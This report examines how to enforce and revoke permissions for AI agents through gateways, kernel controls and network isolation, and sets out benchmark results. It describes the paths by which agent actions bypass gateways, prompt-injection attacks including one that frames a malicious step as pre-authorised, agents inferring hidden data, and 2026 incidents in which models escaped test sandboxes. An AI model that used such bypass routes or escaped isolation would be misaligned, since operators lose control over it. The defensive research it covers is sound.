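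The check has to test every condition against the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund when the case file is at version 7. Someone edits the file, and the manager approves the refund again at version 8 but then withdraws that second approval. A system that looks separately for an unrevoked approval and for an approval of the current version will find the first at version 7 and the second at version 8, although no valid approval covers the current file.

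In one experiment, coding agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after losing permission to do so. A publishing service that checked only whether the code had changed published it in all 12 cases, while a service that also checked the permission at publication never did. In 11 of 12 cases, the agents then published to a test environment for which they had separate permission. The instructions had named that alternative, so the result doesn't show that agents would find a safe fallback themselves.

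### Delegated, queued and half-finished work

By the time the manager revokes the permission, the refund agent may have passed a case to another agent, queued some refunds and sent others to the payment company. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. For the shop:

| State of the work | What the shop can do |
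|---|---|
| The agent hasn't requested the refund | Refuse it at the gateway |
| The refund is in a queue | Refuse it when it leaves the queue, if a check exists there |
| The request timed out and nobody knows the outcome | Ask the payment company before retrying |
| The customer has the money | Try to recover it separately |
| The agent has read or sent customer data | Limit further use, but not recall the data |

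Stopping the agent's program isn't enough, because tool calls it has already made can keep running. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several agent frameworks. CrewAI has time and iteration limits but no command to stop or cancel. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a run, but it doesn't stop tools that run synchronously. Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". *Stop Means Stop* (2026) traces this problem to the orphaned computations of early distributed systems, where a remote machine kept working after the program that had called it was gone. It proposes a fence at the tool boundary that refuses the leftover calls.

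*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) extends the fence to work spread over several systems. Every delegated permission traces back to a root, such as the finance manager's original grant, and carries the root's epoch number. To revoke epoch 7, the system first stops issuing or delegating permissions under it, which Zhu and Wang call the root cut. It then installs a fence wherever an action can take effect, and each fence refuses calls that depend on epoch 7.

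The tests of these steps used a program that scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through both times. It also went through in the one test with a root cut but no fence, because the program had scheduled it before the cut. With both the cut and the fence, the system refused it both times. The fence also stayed in place after a restart. All 17 cases ran locally without outside services, so they test the logic of the design but not whether a real payment company would support it.

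Some refunds may go through after the root cut but before the fence is installed. The protocol requires a receipt for each, which would give the manager a list to review.

Two systems can both accurately report that they have no work waiting while a message between them is still in transit. The shop's system may report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a refund request, and the payment company may report an empty queue just before that request arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore match every message sent before the cut with a record that the other side accepted it, refused it or let it expire. If a courier's agent can't provide such records, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

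Revocation also shouldn't stop work that someone else has authorised. Suppose a claims agent is handling a case for both the finance manager and the warehouse manager, and only the finance manager withdraws permission. Shutting down the agent would interrupt legitimate work, but if it carried on unchanged, it might keep using the finance manager's authority. Zhu and Wang let the remaining work continue only after the system switches it to a current permission that is sufficient without the revoked one. *VERA* likewise preserves authority that has another valid path. Its rule assumes that either manager's permission is enough. If company policy requires both, withdrawing one should stop the work.

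Some permissions should end without anyone revoking them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a permission can outlast its purpose, for example when a token remains valid after the task is complete. If the claims agent closes the case at 15:00 but its token is valid until 16:00, an attacker has an hour to use a permission the agent no longer needs. Making the token expire when the task ends, or at its set time if that comes first, would close this gap.

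### What fresher permissions cost

More frequent checks shorten the time an agent can act on a revoked permission, but they make the agent's work depend on more systems. Liu and colleagues modelled ten revocation mechanisms with 1,000 gateways and blocked revocations from reaching some of them. With 20% of gateways blocked, checking every call and refusing it if the check returned an error reduced availability for legitimate calls by a fifth. This method also took 600 messages per gateway, compared with 6 for polling a log of revocations every 10 seconds.

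Pushing events and using a separate route to repair missed deliveries allowed 0.9 stale calls per gateway with 8 messages, whereas log polling allowed 50.5. Neither method reduced availability. With 50% suppression, the combination still allowed only 1.7 stale calls, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the preset limit of 8.1. The comparison used simplified models of each mechanism, so it is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing a product.

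Parakhin warns that pushed invalidation can hang or fail open if it has to wait for an offline agent's reply. A permission that expires after *n* calls avoids that wait, but the agent has to renew it for 2% of calls when *n* = 50 and 10% when *n* = 10. If the authority is down when the permission expires, the agent has to stop even though nobody has revoked it.

Checking a permission at the moment of action can be fast. Santos-Grueiro's monitor added less than 1 ms on average to operations that took 47 to 57 ms. But if the approval service fails, legitimate actions fail too, and a reservation may expire before the agent can use it.

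Asking people to reauthorise work has a different drawback. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests tire people and lead them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. If the finance manager grants one to stop the interruptions, stricter checks will have left the agent with more access than before.

The shop can avoid some of these drawbacks by giving each agent its own credential at the payment company. The gateway would still hold the credentials, but the manager could disable the refund agent's without affecting the others. If the payment company checks the credential's current status on every request, it will refuse the agent's refunds even when they come from a gateway that missed the revocation. With one shared credential, she would have to stop every agent's refunds to be sure of stopping this agent's.

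## Actions that never pass through the gateway

The refund agent's three tools all run on remote servers, so the gateway receives every refund, lookup and message. Suppose the developers add a tool that runs short scripts, because the agent keeps making mistakes adding up the prices of several returned items. A script can also read files on the agent's machine and open network connections. None of this reaches the gateway, and nothing in the gateway's log shows that these actions are missing.

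A gateway achieves complete mediation only if the agent has no other way to act. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) presents a framework for measuring a control's coverage, the share of an agent's possible routes of action that the control checks.

### Fifteen paths

The framework lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, in nine families. The examples below are adapted to the shop.

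| Family | Paths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | A tool that changes only the harness's memory; a tool that uses files or the network itself | Adding up prices; saving a receipt |
| Started programs | A program that ends with the tool call; a program that keeps running afterwards | Resizing a photo of the lamp; watching for courier updates |
| Network connections | A direct connection to an outside system; a request to a helper program on the same machine | Fetching a courier's web page; querying a local database |
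| Remote tool call | A call to a tool server over HTTP, the web's protocol | `issue_refund` |
| Local tool call | A call through a pipe to a program the harness started; a call over another local channel | Using a tool server installed beside the agent |
| Nested tool call | A tool that calls another tool server | A returns tool that calls `issue_refund` |
| Delegation | A task for another agent | Passing a case to the claims agent |
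| Deferred work | A task left with a scheduler or similar service | A report that runs overnight |
| Outside tool dispatch | Acting on the model's text without a tool call; a protocol request that isn't a tool call; a request from a tool server back to the harness | Saving a file because the model's reply contained one |

Some of these paths differ only in timing. A check on a tool call also covers a program that the call starts, but if the program keeps running after the call ends, nobody checks what it does later.

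Local tool calls are easy to overlook because they use the same protocol as remote ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains that a local MCP server is a package on the user's machine that the host application launches as needed. It runs with the user's identity and can use the user's files. Calls to it don't cross a network, so a gateway doesn't receive them unless someone sets up the server to run behind it.

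The researchers compiled the list by examining real harnesses and debating candidates with two AI models. The list is reasonable, but they don't prove that it is complete.

### Eight placements of a control

For each path, Toyoda and colleagues worked out what would happen under eight arrangements. An action is "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point and "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter. Otherwise it is "bypassed". Some outcomes are conditional on how the operator has connected the parts. The table counts only the paths that a control checks unconditionally.

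| Placement | Paths checked (of 15) | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Contents and headers of the calls it receives |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | 1, and direct connections prevented | The same |
| The same, with local tool servers behind the gateway | 3, and direct connections prevented | The same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
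| The harness's permissions plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs and use the network. A control there could check 13 paths, and whether it could check a 14th depends on the set-up. It can't observe a tool that only changes the harness's memory, because such a tool makes no request to the kernel.

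Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool inside the harness performs itself;
- requests to a helper program on the same machine;
- tasks left with a scheduler;
- programs that outlast their tool call;
- requests from a tool server back to the harness.

Combining a gateway with the harness's permission system doesn't close these paths. The operator gets more detail about calls the harness already checks, but the number of checked paths stays at five.

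The counts give every path the same weight, so they are a poor measure of risk for any particular agent. The original refund agent does all its work through remote tool calls, so a gateway that checks those calls checks everything the agent does. A coding agent works largely through files and programs on its own machine, and the same gateway would miss most of that work. The paths also overlap slightly. A tool inside the harness that opens its own connection falls under one of the five paths that escape the gateway, but a network that blocks direct connections would presumably stop it.

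### Comparing the control's log with the kernel's

A control's own log can't show what the control missed. guardscope therefore compares it with the record of Tracee, a monitoring program that observes the kernel and that the tested control can't modify. A test has four steps:

1. The framework starts the harness and the control, and continues only if the control refuses a forbidden action and logs the refusal.
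2. It feeds 15 fixed actions to the harness. No language model is involved, so every run attempts the same actions.
3. It matches the control's records with Tracee's.
4. It classifies each action. If the control claims to have refused one, the framework confirms that the action left no trace in the kernel's record.

Without the first step, a control that was still starting up would appear to have poor coverage.

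Seven of the actions were tool calls, some over HTTP and some to a local server. The other eight wrote files, started programs, accessed credentials or opened direct network connections. Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with the Pi agent harness. The main gateway was the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The kernel-level control was ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues' system, which lets agents add rules for themselves.

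| Placement | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | Only HTTP calls checked | All bypassed |
| The same, with other network traffic blocked | Only HTTP calls checked | Two prevented, six bypassed |
| The same, with local tool servers behind the gateway | All checked | Two prevented, six bypassed |
| The three placements that use the harness | All checked | All bypassed |
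| Kernel, with ActPlane | All bypassed | Seven checked, one bypassed |

ActPlane checked 7 of the 15 actions. It runs only at certain hooks, which are points where the kernel passes an event to the control's code, and none of its hooks covered the tool calls. It also missed one direct network connection because of a documented gap. These are limits of the version tested, since a kernel-level control could in principle check far more actions. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the kernels the researchers tried, so they had to keep the test machine on that one.

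The controls missed different actions, so by these counts a deployment with both harness checks and ActPlane would have checked 14 of the 15. Blocking direct connections would have dealt with the last one. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers but didn't test this combination.

The workload used only four of the 15 paths: remote tool calls, local tool calls through a pipe, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. According to that analysis, harness controls check the programs a tool starts, but every program started in the tests bypassed them. This is probably because the test harness started these programs directly, without a tool call for its controls to check.

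Guardscope also counts an action as checked when the gateway decides it wrongly, for example when a faulty rule lets the gateway approve a $240 refund. The study didn't test whether any control stops an attacker, and a single confirmed refusal by ActPlane doesn't establish that it enforces its rules reliably.

### Why the widest view carries the least meaning

When the refund agent requests $150 on order A-1042, the gateway receives the tool name, the order number and the amount. The harness can also identify the conversation the request came from. The kernel handles an encrypted connection from one program to another machine, and nothing at that level identifies it as a refund or shows that the amount is below $200.

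In *AgentBouncer*'s example from software development, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear in the kernel's record as a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A rule based on connections alone would have to allow both or block both. The record also includes events from programs unrelated to the agent, and by itself it doesn't show which tool call caused an event.

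A kernel-level control can enforce only some rules. Of the 1,361 rules in the instruction files that Zheng and colleagues studied, 38% required inspecting the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't do. Another 45% concerned one or more system events, such as running a command or opening a file, and these suit kernel-level enforcement. The shop could use a control like ActPlane to keep the script tool away from a folder of customer records, but it would still have to enforce the refund limit at the gateway.

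For rules about system events, monitoring from the kernel detects many more violations than examining tool calls. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent generate 114 sequences of actions that broke a set of 38 rules and 76 that complied. Some violations happened directly in a tool call, and others inside a program that the tool call had started. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for three methods that examined tool calls. Those methods caught almost none of the violations inside apparently harmless programs.

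This doesn't contradict ActPlane's low count in guardscope. Zheng and colleagues chose rules that the operating system could enforce, so breaking them produced events that a kernel-level control might catch, whereas nearly half of guardscope's actions were tool calls, for which ActPlane had no hook. Most of ActPlane's misses in its own test came from badly translated rules. After a model revised the rules once using evidence from the misses, detection rose to 94.7%, although some of the test cases were the ones that had prompted the revision.

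An operating system's refusals are usually uninformative too. ActPlane adds an explanation, such as "run the tests before saving this change". Agents complied after 97.7% of detected violations with these explanations, and after 31.4% without them. Explaining a refusal is safer for a rule like "run the tests first" than for a fraud check, because knowing a rule like that mainly helps the agent follow it.

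With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by only 1.9%. Its "block" rules refuse an operation before it happens, but its "kill" rules end the program only afterwards, which is too late if the program has already sent customer data.

### Blocking the other routes

Operators rarely try to make the gateway understand every path. Instead, they remove the agent's other ways of reaching anything important.

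A default-deny network blocks every connection that the operator hasn't explicitly allowed. In a deployment profile for *aiAuthZ*, the agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. It also has no access to the host machine's files, so a built-in tool that doesn't use the gateway has little to act on. With this setup, the shop's new script tool could still add up prices, but its scripts couldn't contact an outside website.

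*Stop Means Stop* lists channels that network isolation doesn't cover, including shared files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine. A filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, can close those channels. The paper treats developer discipline and automatic scans of the code as a last resort, for machines where the operating system can't enforce the boundary.

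A complete block is often impractical because agents need software packages and web services. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model developer instead filters traffic from its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run code. Each sandbox has a separate component that forwards only the traffic its policy allows. Requests for packages can go to internal copies, but some requests still reach outside services. A shared service logs every request under the sandbox it came from. The developer also installed its own certificate in the sandboxes so that it can inspect encrypted traffic.

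*AgentBouncer* uses a simple kernel rule that allows connections only within the machine or to a proxy. Traffic leaving the machine therefore has to go through the proxy, which examines the address, method and contents of each request so that the kernel rule doesn't need to interpret them.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a sandbox with no route to outside systems. A guard examines each proposed call, and if it approves a request to an outside system, the harness makes that request for the agent. The sandbox therefore needs no exceptions for legitimate traffic. A refusal logged under the sandbox's name isn't always evidence that the sandbox works, because the harness refuses some calls before they reach it.

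*aiAuthZ* ranks keeping credentials only at the gateway above network isolation. It ranks both above a tool that scans configuration files and reports an error if the agent has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's. But keeping credentials at the gateway protects only resources that require them, so the script tool could still delete local files, or post customer data to a public website if the network allowed it.

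When Claude works from Slack in an environment hosted by Anthropic, each thread has a sandbox that stores no credentials, and a proxy adds credentials to outgoing calls. The documentation excludes GitHub requests and git operations from this description, so an operator would need to find out separately how the service controls them. Other vendors may not disclose such details. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxing products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products.

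The back-end systems should refuse callers other than the gateway. *Exposed by Design* warns that a remote MCP server without access controls accepts requests from anyone on the internet. MCP makes its standard login method optional. By May 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints, though that figure doesn't show how many lacked a login. If the shop's order server were publicly reachable without a login, the gateway's rules would apply only to agents that went through the gateway.

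### When isolation failed in 2026

Three organisations reported in 2026 that AI agents had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests:

- OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.
- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left internet access open.
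- AISI's *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

These tests ran with reduced safeguards and gave the agents offensive tasks, so they don't show how often a shop's support agent would do anything similar. They are still relevant to network isolation because the boundary failed for a different reason in each case. OpenAI's had exploitable flaws, the one in Anthropic's tests wasn't closed, and AISI deliberately left internet access on.

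The responses differ accordingly. OpenAI has added network controls designed so that one compromised program or supporting service isn't enough to give an agent internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow connections only to the model's interface by default, keep the interface's keys outside the sandbox, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Its own computing clusters block outbound traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity. AISI is adding finer network controls and will require a reason for granting internet access.

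An ordinary operator can test its boundary too. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends trying to call the protected system directly with the agent's actual credentials, then stopping the gateway and confirming that no other program can carry out the operation. The shop could try this in a test environment with a one-cent refund. If the refund succeeds while the gateway is off, the payment system can still be reached without going through the gateway.

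The test should also cover retries, background programs and spare credentials, since any of these could provide another route. Running the gateway in observation mode can reveal missing connectors and mapping errors, but it can't replace the test because it doesn't show that the gateway would have prevented anything. *ZeroGate* also advises operators to leave uncovered routes out of any claim about what they enforce. The shop, for example, would state that the gateway enforces the refund limit, and state separately what isolates the script tool.

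## Measured effects on safety and usefulness

Millstone and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how much harm a gateway prevents and how much useful work it blocks. They evaluated OBPE, their design in which an agent's policy can only narrow what the data's owner allows. They all work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of OBPE, but the test used a simplified prototype that they have published.

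### The OBPE experiment

The agents worked with simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. Millstone and colleagues prepared 71 tasks and ran each one three times under each of 17 combinations of model and set-up, for a total of 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

The raw agents got only a short description of their role and tools. The prompted agents also got six rules about handling data. A third group kept the six rules and sent its calls through the gateway, an HTTP proxy outside the agent. The main outcomes were:

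- Trace failure: the log shows that protected data reached the model's context, that the final answer contained an exact protected value, or that a forbidden change took effect.
- Task fulfilled: a language model acting as judge found that the agent did what the user asked, even if policy should have stopped it.
- Safe and useful: the agent did the allowed work and made the expected tool call, with no trace failure, and the judge found that the answer revealed no protected fact, even in other words.

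The table gives the share of trials with each outcome, and splits trace failures into their three kinds.

| Outcome | Raw agent | Prompt only | Prompt and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
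| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Most trace failures consisted of protected data reaching the model. The prompt could do little to prevent this, because an agent has to read a record before it can decide what to leave out of its answer. The prompt was much more effective on the answers, reducing exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7%. An operator who cares only about what the agent reveals or changes would therefore see a smaller benefit from the gateway than the drop from 57.6% to 0.2% suggests. Exposure still matters for the refund agent because it can message outside addresses.

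The tasks came from 35 scenarios, some with a single task and one with twelve. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the gateway reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Each of the four models had a reduction between 32.4 and 49.3 points.

### Why fulfilment fell and safe completion rose

With the gateway, agents fulfilled fewer tasks, but safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (95% interval 9.5 to 35.2), again with scenarios weighted equally. Both results are possible because most of the tasks the prompted agents fulfilled didn't meet the stricter standard of safe and useful completion.

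At the unweighted rates, an agent handling 100 customer requests at the shop would satisfy 79 customers without the gateway, but only 22 of them safely. In the other 57 cases, it might have read a stranger's order or exceeded a refund limit. With the gateway, it would satisfy 61 customers, 59 of them safely.

Fulfilment fell partly by design, because the policy was meant to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval. The judge counted each of these twelve as unfulfilled when the gateway denied or held it. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the gateway narrowed the request or filtered the reply, and 90.0% of the five it was meant to leave alone. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often a gateway refuses ordinary requests. A shop whose agent mostly issues small, legitimate refunds would probably see a smaller fall in fulfilment.

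The fulfilment figures also depend on the judges. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.8. Under the second judge, GPT-5, safe and useful completion rose by 19.1 points. The two agreed on whether a task was fulfilled in 87.2% of trials, and no person settled their disagreements. The trace-failure figures are more reliable because they come from the logs. Assigning every missing outcome in the least favourable way still gives a reduction in trace failures of 33.8 points. Excluding the 116 trials in which the simulated back end mishandled a query gives a reduction of 40.5 points.

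The experiment also didn't test whether the policy was right. The same team defined the protected data and wrote the rules that protect it, so the 0.2% failure rate doesn't measure how often the shop's finance manager will write the wrong rule. The paper reports no results from production. The test didn't cover the paper's production write controls or human approvals, or limits that depend on earlier calls, such as the refund agent's $1,000 a day.

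### Which controls prevented the failures

Millstone and colleagues also tested prompted Sonnet agents, adding the gateway's controls one group at a time. Record controls can block a call, narrow a search or drop whole records from a reply. The write guard removes fields that the agent isn't allowed to change.

| Controls in use | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
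| Record controls | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Plus removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Plus masking fields and the write guard | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Plus masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Without the gateway, 38.1% of the prompted Sonnet trials had no trace failure, and record controls alone raised this by only about nine points. Most of the improvement came from editing what the model could read or write, so a gateway that only allows or refuses whole tool calls would probably have done much worse than the full system on these tasks.

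When the check happens also matters. In another set-up, a Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewer read the agent's messages and could replace them, but tool calls went through unchecked. The trace failure rate was 58.6%, since the reviewer could neither remove data the model had already read nor undo a change. The set-up also required 930 extra model calls.

### Attackers and inferred facts

For 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 acted as an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs against prompted agents (74.9%), and in 2 of 227 against agents that also had the gateway (0.9%). The attacker had no information about the policy and didn't probe the connectors, so an attacker who had studied the gateway might succeed more often.

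The gateway didn't stop agents from working out protected facts, because removing a field is weak protection when an agent can reconstruct it from the remaining fields. In four of 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the final answer contained an exact email address that had never reached the model. The agent had combined a person's name with the usual form of the organisation's addresses, sometimes while explaining why it wouldn't disclose the address.

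In one trial, an agent searched a hidden email field and reported how many records matched. The trace failure rate, which is based on logs, recorded no failure in that trial, so it misses some leaks. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts or limiting repeated queries, but they didn't test either. The gateway reduced disclosure from 8.8% to 1.6% by the main judge's broader measure, which includes paraphrased and inferred facts.

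### Gateways in their default configuration

These results depend on a detailed policy. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested seven widely used gateways in their default configurations, on 450 harmless and adversarial tasks in customer management, finance and travel. With GPT-5.4 as the model, agents behind agentgateway, the product in Baeke's walk-through, completed 86.7% of harmless tasks, but attacks hidden in tools or in the data the tools returned succeeded 46.0% of the time.

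Four of the gateways gave the model the full list of tools, and indirect attacks against them succeeded 47.2% of the time on average. The other three made the model search for tools, which reduced the average to 30.9% because malicious tool descriptions reached the model less often. Attacks in the user's own request succeeded about 44% of the time against both types.

The main comparison includes no agents running without a gateway, so it can't show whether installing one helped. It does show that routing calls through a gateway leaves many attacks possible without suitable rules. By contrast, *aiAuthZ* reports a small live test over MCP with a restrictive policy. The model attempted four dangerous calls, including one to delete the audit log, and the gateway denied them all.

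### Progent and ActGov

Other researchers have tested the rules without testing a gateway. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) inserts a module between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that permit only the calls the task needs. The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A solver checks whether each change would widen the agent's permissions, and changes that would widen them need approval.

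The main benchmark was AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material such as emails and web pages. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that in the same evaluation, which used GPT-4o, completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, while completion under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, perhaps because fewer attacks diverted the agent. This set-up approved every widening automatically, so the approval requirement can't explain the low attack success rate.

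In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the rules before deployment, a solver checks them, and people review them. At run time, a model extracts facts such as where an argument came from, and fixed rules determine how the call is handled. This check sits between the model and the tool interface. The paper compares ActGov with Progent and other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro. CaMeL, the last defence listed, keeps the agent's plan separate from untrusted data.

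| Defence | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks successful | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attacks rarely succeeded against this model even without a defence, so ActGov prevented only about eight attacks per hundred on AgentDyn, while reducing the completion rate for harmless tasks by nearly 17 points. With the other three models, the reduction was 0 to 3.4 points. CaMeL's low scores may reflect how Zhang and colleagues adapted it, since its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it.

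Progent blocked most attacks on AgentDyn, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues applied the ActGov rules they had developed on AgentDojo to the unfamiliar tasks in AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of harmless tasks. A low attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that a policy is correct, because a policy that refuses nearly everything also achieves it.

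### Attacks designed to beat Progent

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write that attackers who adapted to twelve published defences that work inside or alongside the model got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether Progent would hold up better. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of the same general kind, and their results haven't been peer-reviewed.

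An adapted attack targeted the model that writes Progent's rules. The injected text described the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, to try to get this model to permit it. On AgentDojo, with the small Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and rule-writer, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent.

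The adapted attack may have been weak, as Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try attacks that use only permitted calls, which would be the obvious way to get around a gateway. For example, an attacker could persuade the refund agent to issue many $150 refunds on different orders.

In this test, Progent sharply reduced task completion under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%. In the office-work part of the benchmark, no attack succeeded even without Progent, but Progent still cut task completion from 56.3% to 28.5%.

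### The Decision Gate study

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested whether checking calls can make agents more reliable when nobody is attacking them. Its system, JevAct, runs in the agent's harness. Before the agent changes a record or gives up on a customer, code checks the facts in the tool records and a small model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If the check finds a problem, the agent gets feedback and another chance.

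All eight models improved on simulated telephone-support tasks, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. This gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. Results on airline tasks were mixed.

Some of the improvement comes from giving the agent another chance. In one airline test with gpt-oss-120b, random objections helped the agent as much as real checks did. With GPT-4.1, rechecking every change without judging it had little effect, while real checks raised the share of tasks completed successfully in all three attempts from 26% to 40%.

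JevAct also doesn't enforce its decisions. After two objections to a change, it carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. If the refund agent asked for $240 three times, the third request would go through.

Even a gateway that refused every flagged call would miss some mistakes. Of 101 incorrect calls in a labelled set, 42 broke none of the rules that the questions checked, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request. Similarly, the shop's gateway would allow a $150 refund on the wrong one of a customer's two orders.

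### Blocked work and delay

The table lists the results side by side but doesn't rank the systems, because the benchmarks and definitions differ. Only the OBPE row clearly reports a test of a separate gateway.

| Test | Where the check ran | Failures or attacks | Tasks completed | Added delay or computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone and colleagues, against prompted agents | Proxy outside the agent | 57.6% to 0.2% | 79.1% to 60.9% | No extra model calls; delay not measured |
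| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Module between agent and tools | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro | Between model and tools | 8.6% to 0.7% | 76.7% to 60.0% | – |
| Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B | Progent's module | 25.8% to 4.2%; 2.6% for the adapted attack | 45.2% to 27.1% under attack | About 15 times as many model calls |
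| *Think Before You Act*, telephone support | Agent's harness | No attacks | Up 16.9 points on average (all three attempts) | 2.72 seconds of GPU time per judge request |

Attack success rates can also overstate the harm. For one set of attacks, AgentDojo counts an attempted call as a success even if a monitor blocks it. Palumbo and colleagues found that their monitor, FORGE, had blocked every such call in the Slack-task runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks.

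When a model decides which calls to block, the gate can stop much of an agent's work. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested a gate on AgentDojo that used a small model to score each proposed call and blocked those it rated too risky. The gate reduced attack success, but only by blocking 78% of all calls. In the office-work tasks, it blocked 85% of calls, although none of the 560 attacks had succeeded without the gate.

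Models also account for most of the delay. Evaluating fixed rules usually takes milliseconds or less, whereas Progent's extra model calls and JevAct's judge can add seconds. *Think Before You Act* leaves measuring the full delay to future work. A gateway's list of tools can also slow an agent. In Zheng and colleagues' test of default gateways, those that gave the model every tool took 20.8 seconds per task, and those that made it search for tools took 30.1. After the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant tools, the times were 64.1 and 38.7 seconds, respectively.

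### Separating the rules from their location

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of moving enforcement outside the agent. The OBPE comparison added the rules, the filtering and the separate proxy all at once. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to run the same rules once in the harness and once in a gateway.

On the existing benchmarks, a gateway and checks in the agent's harness would probably score about the same, because the attackers can influence what the model reads but can't change the software around it. A gateway should do better when the agent can edit its own harness or switch off a check that runs there. A useful test would therefore let the agent do this and give it a task that would be easier to finish that way.
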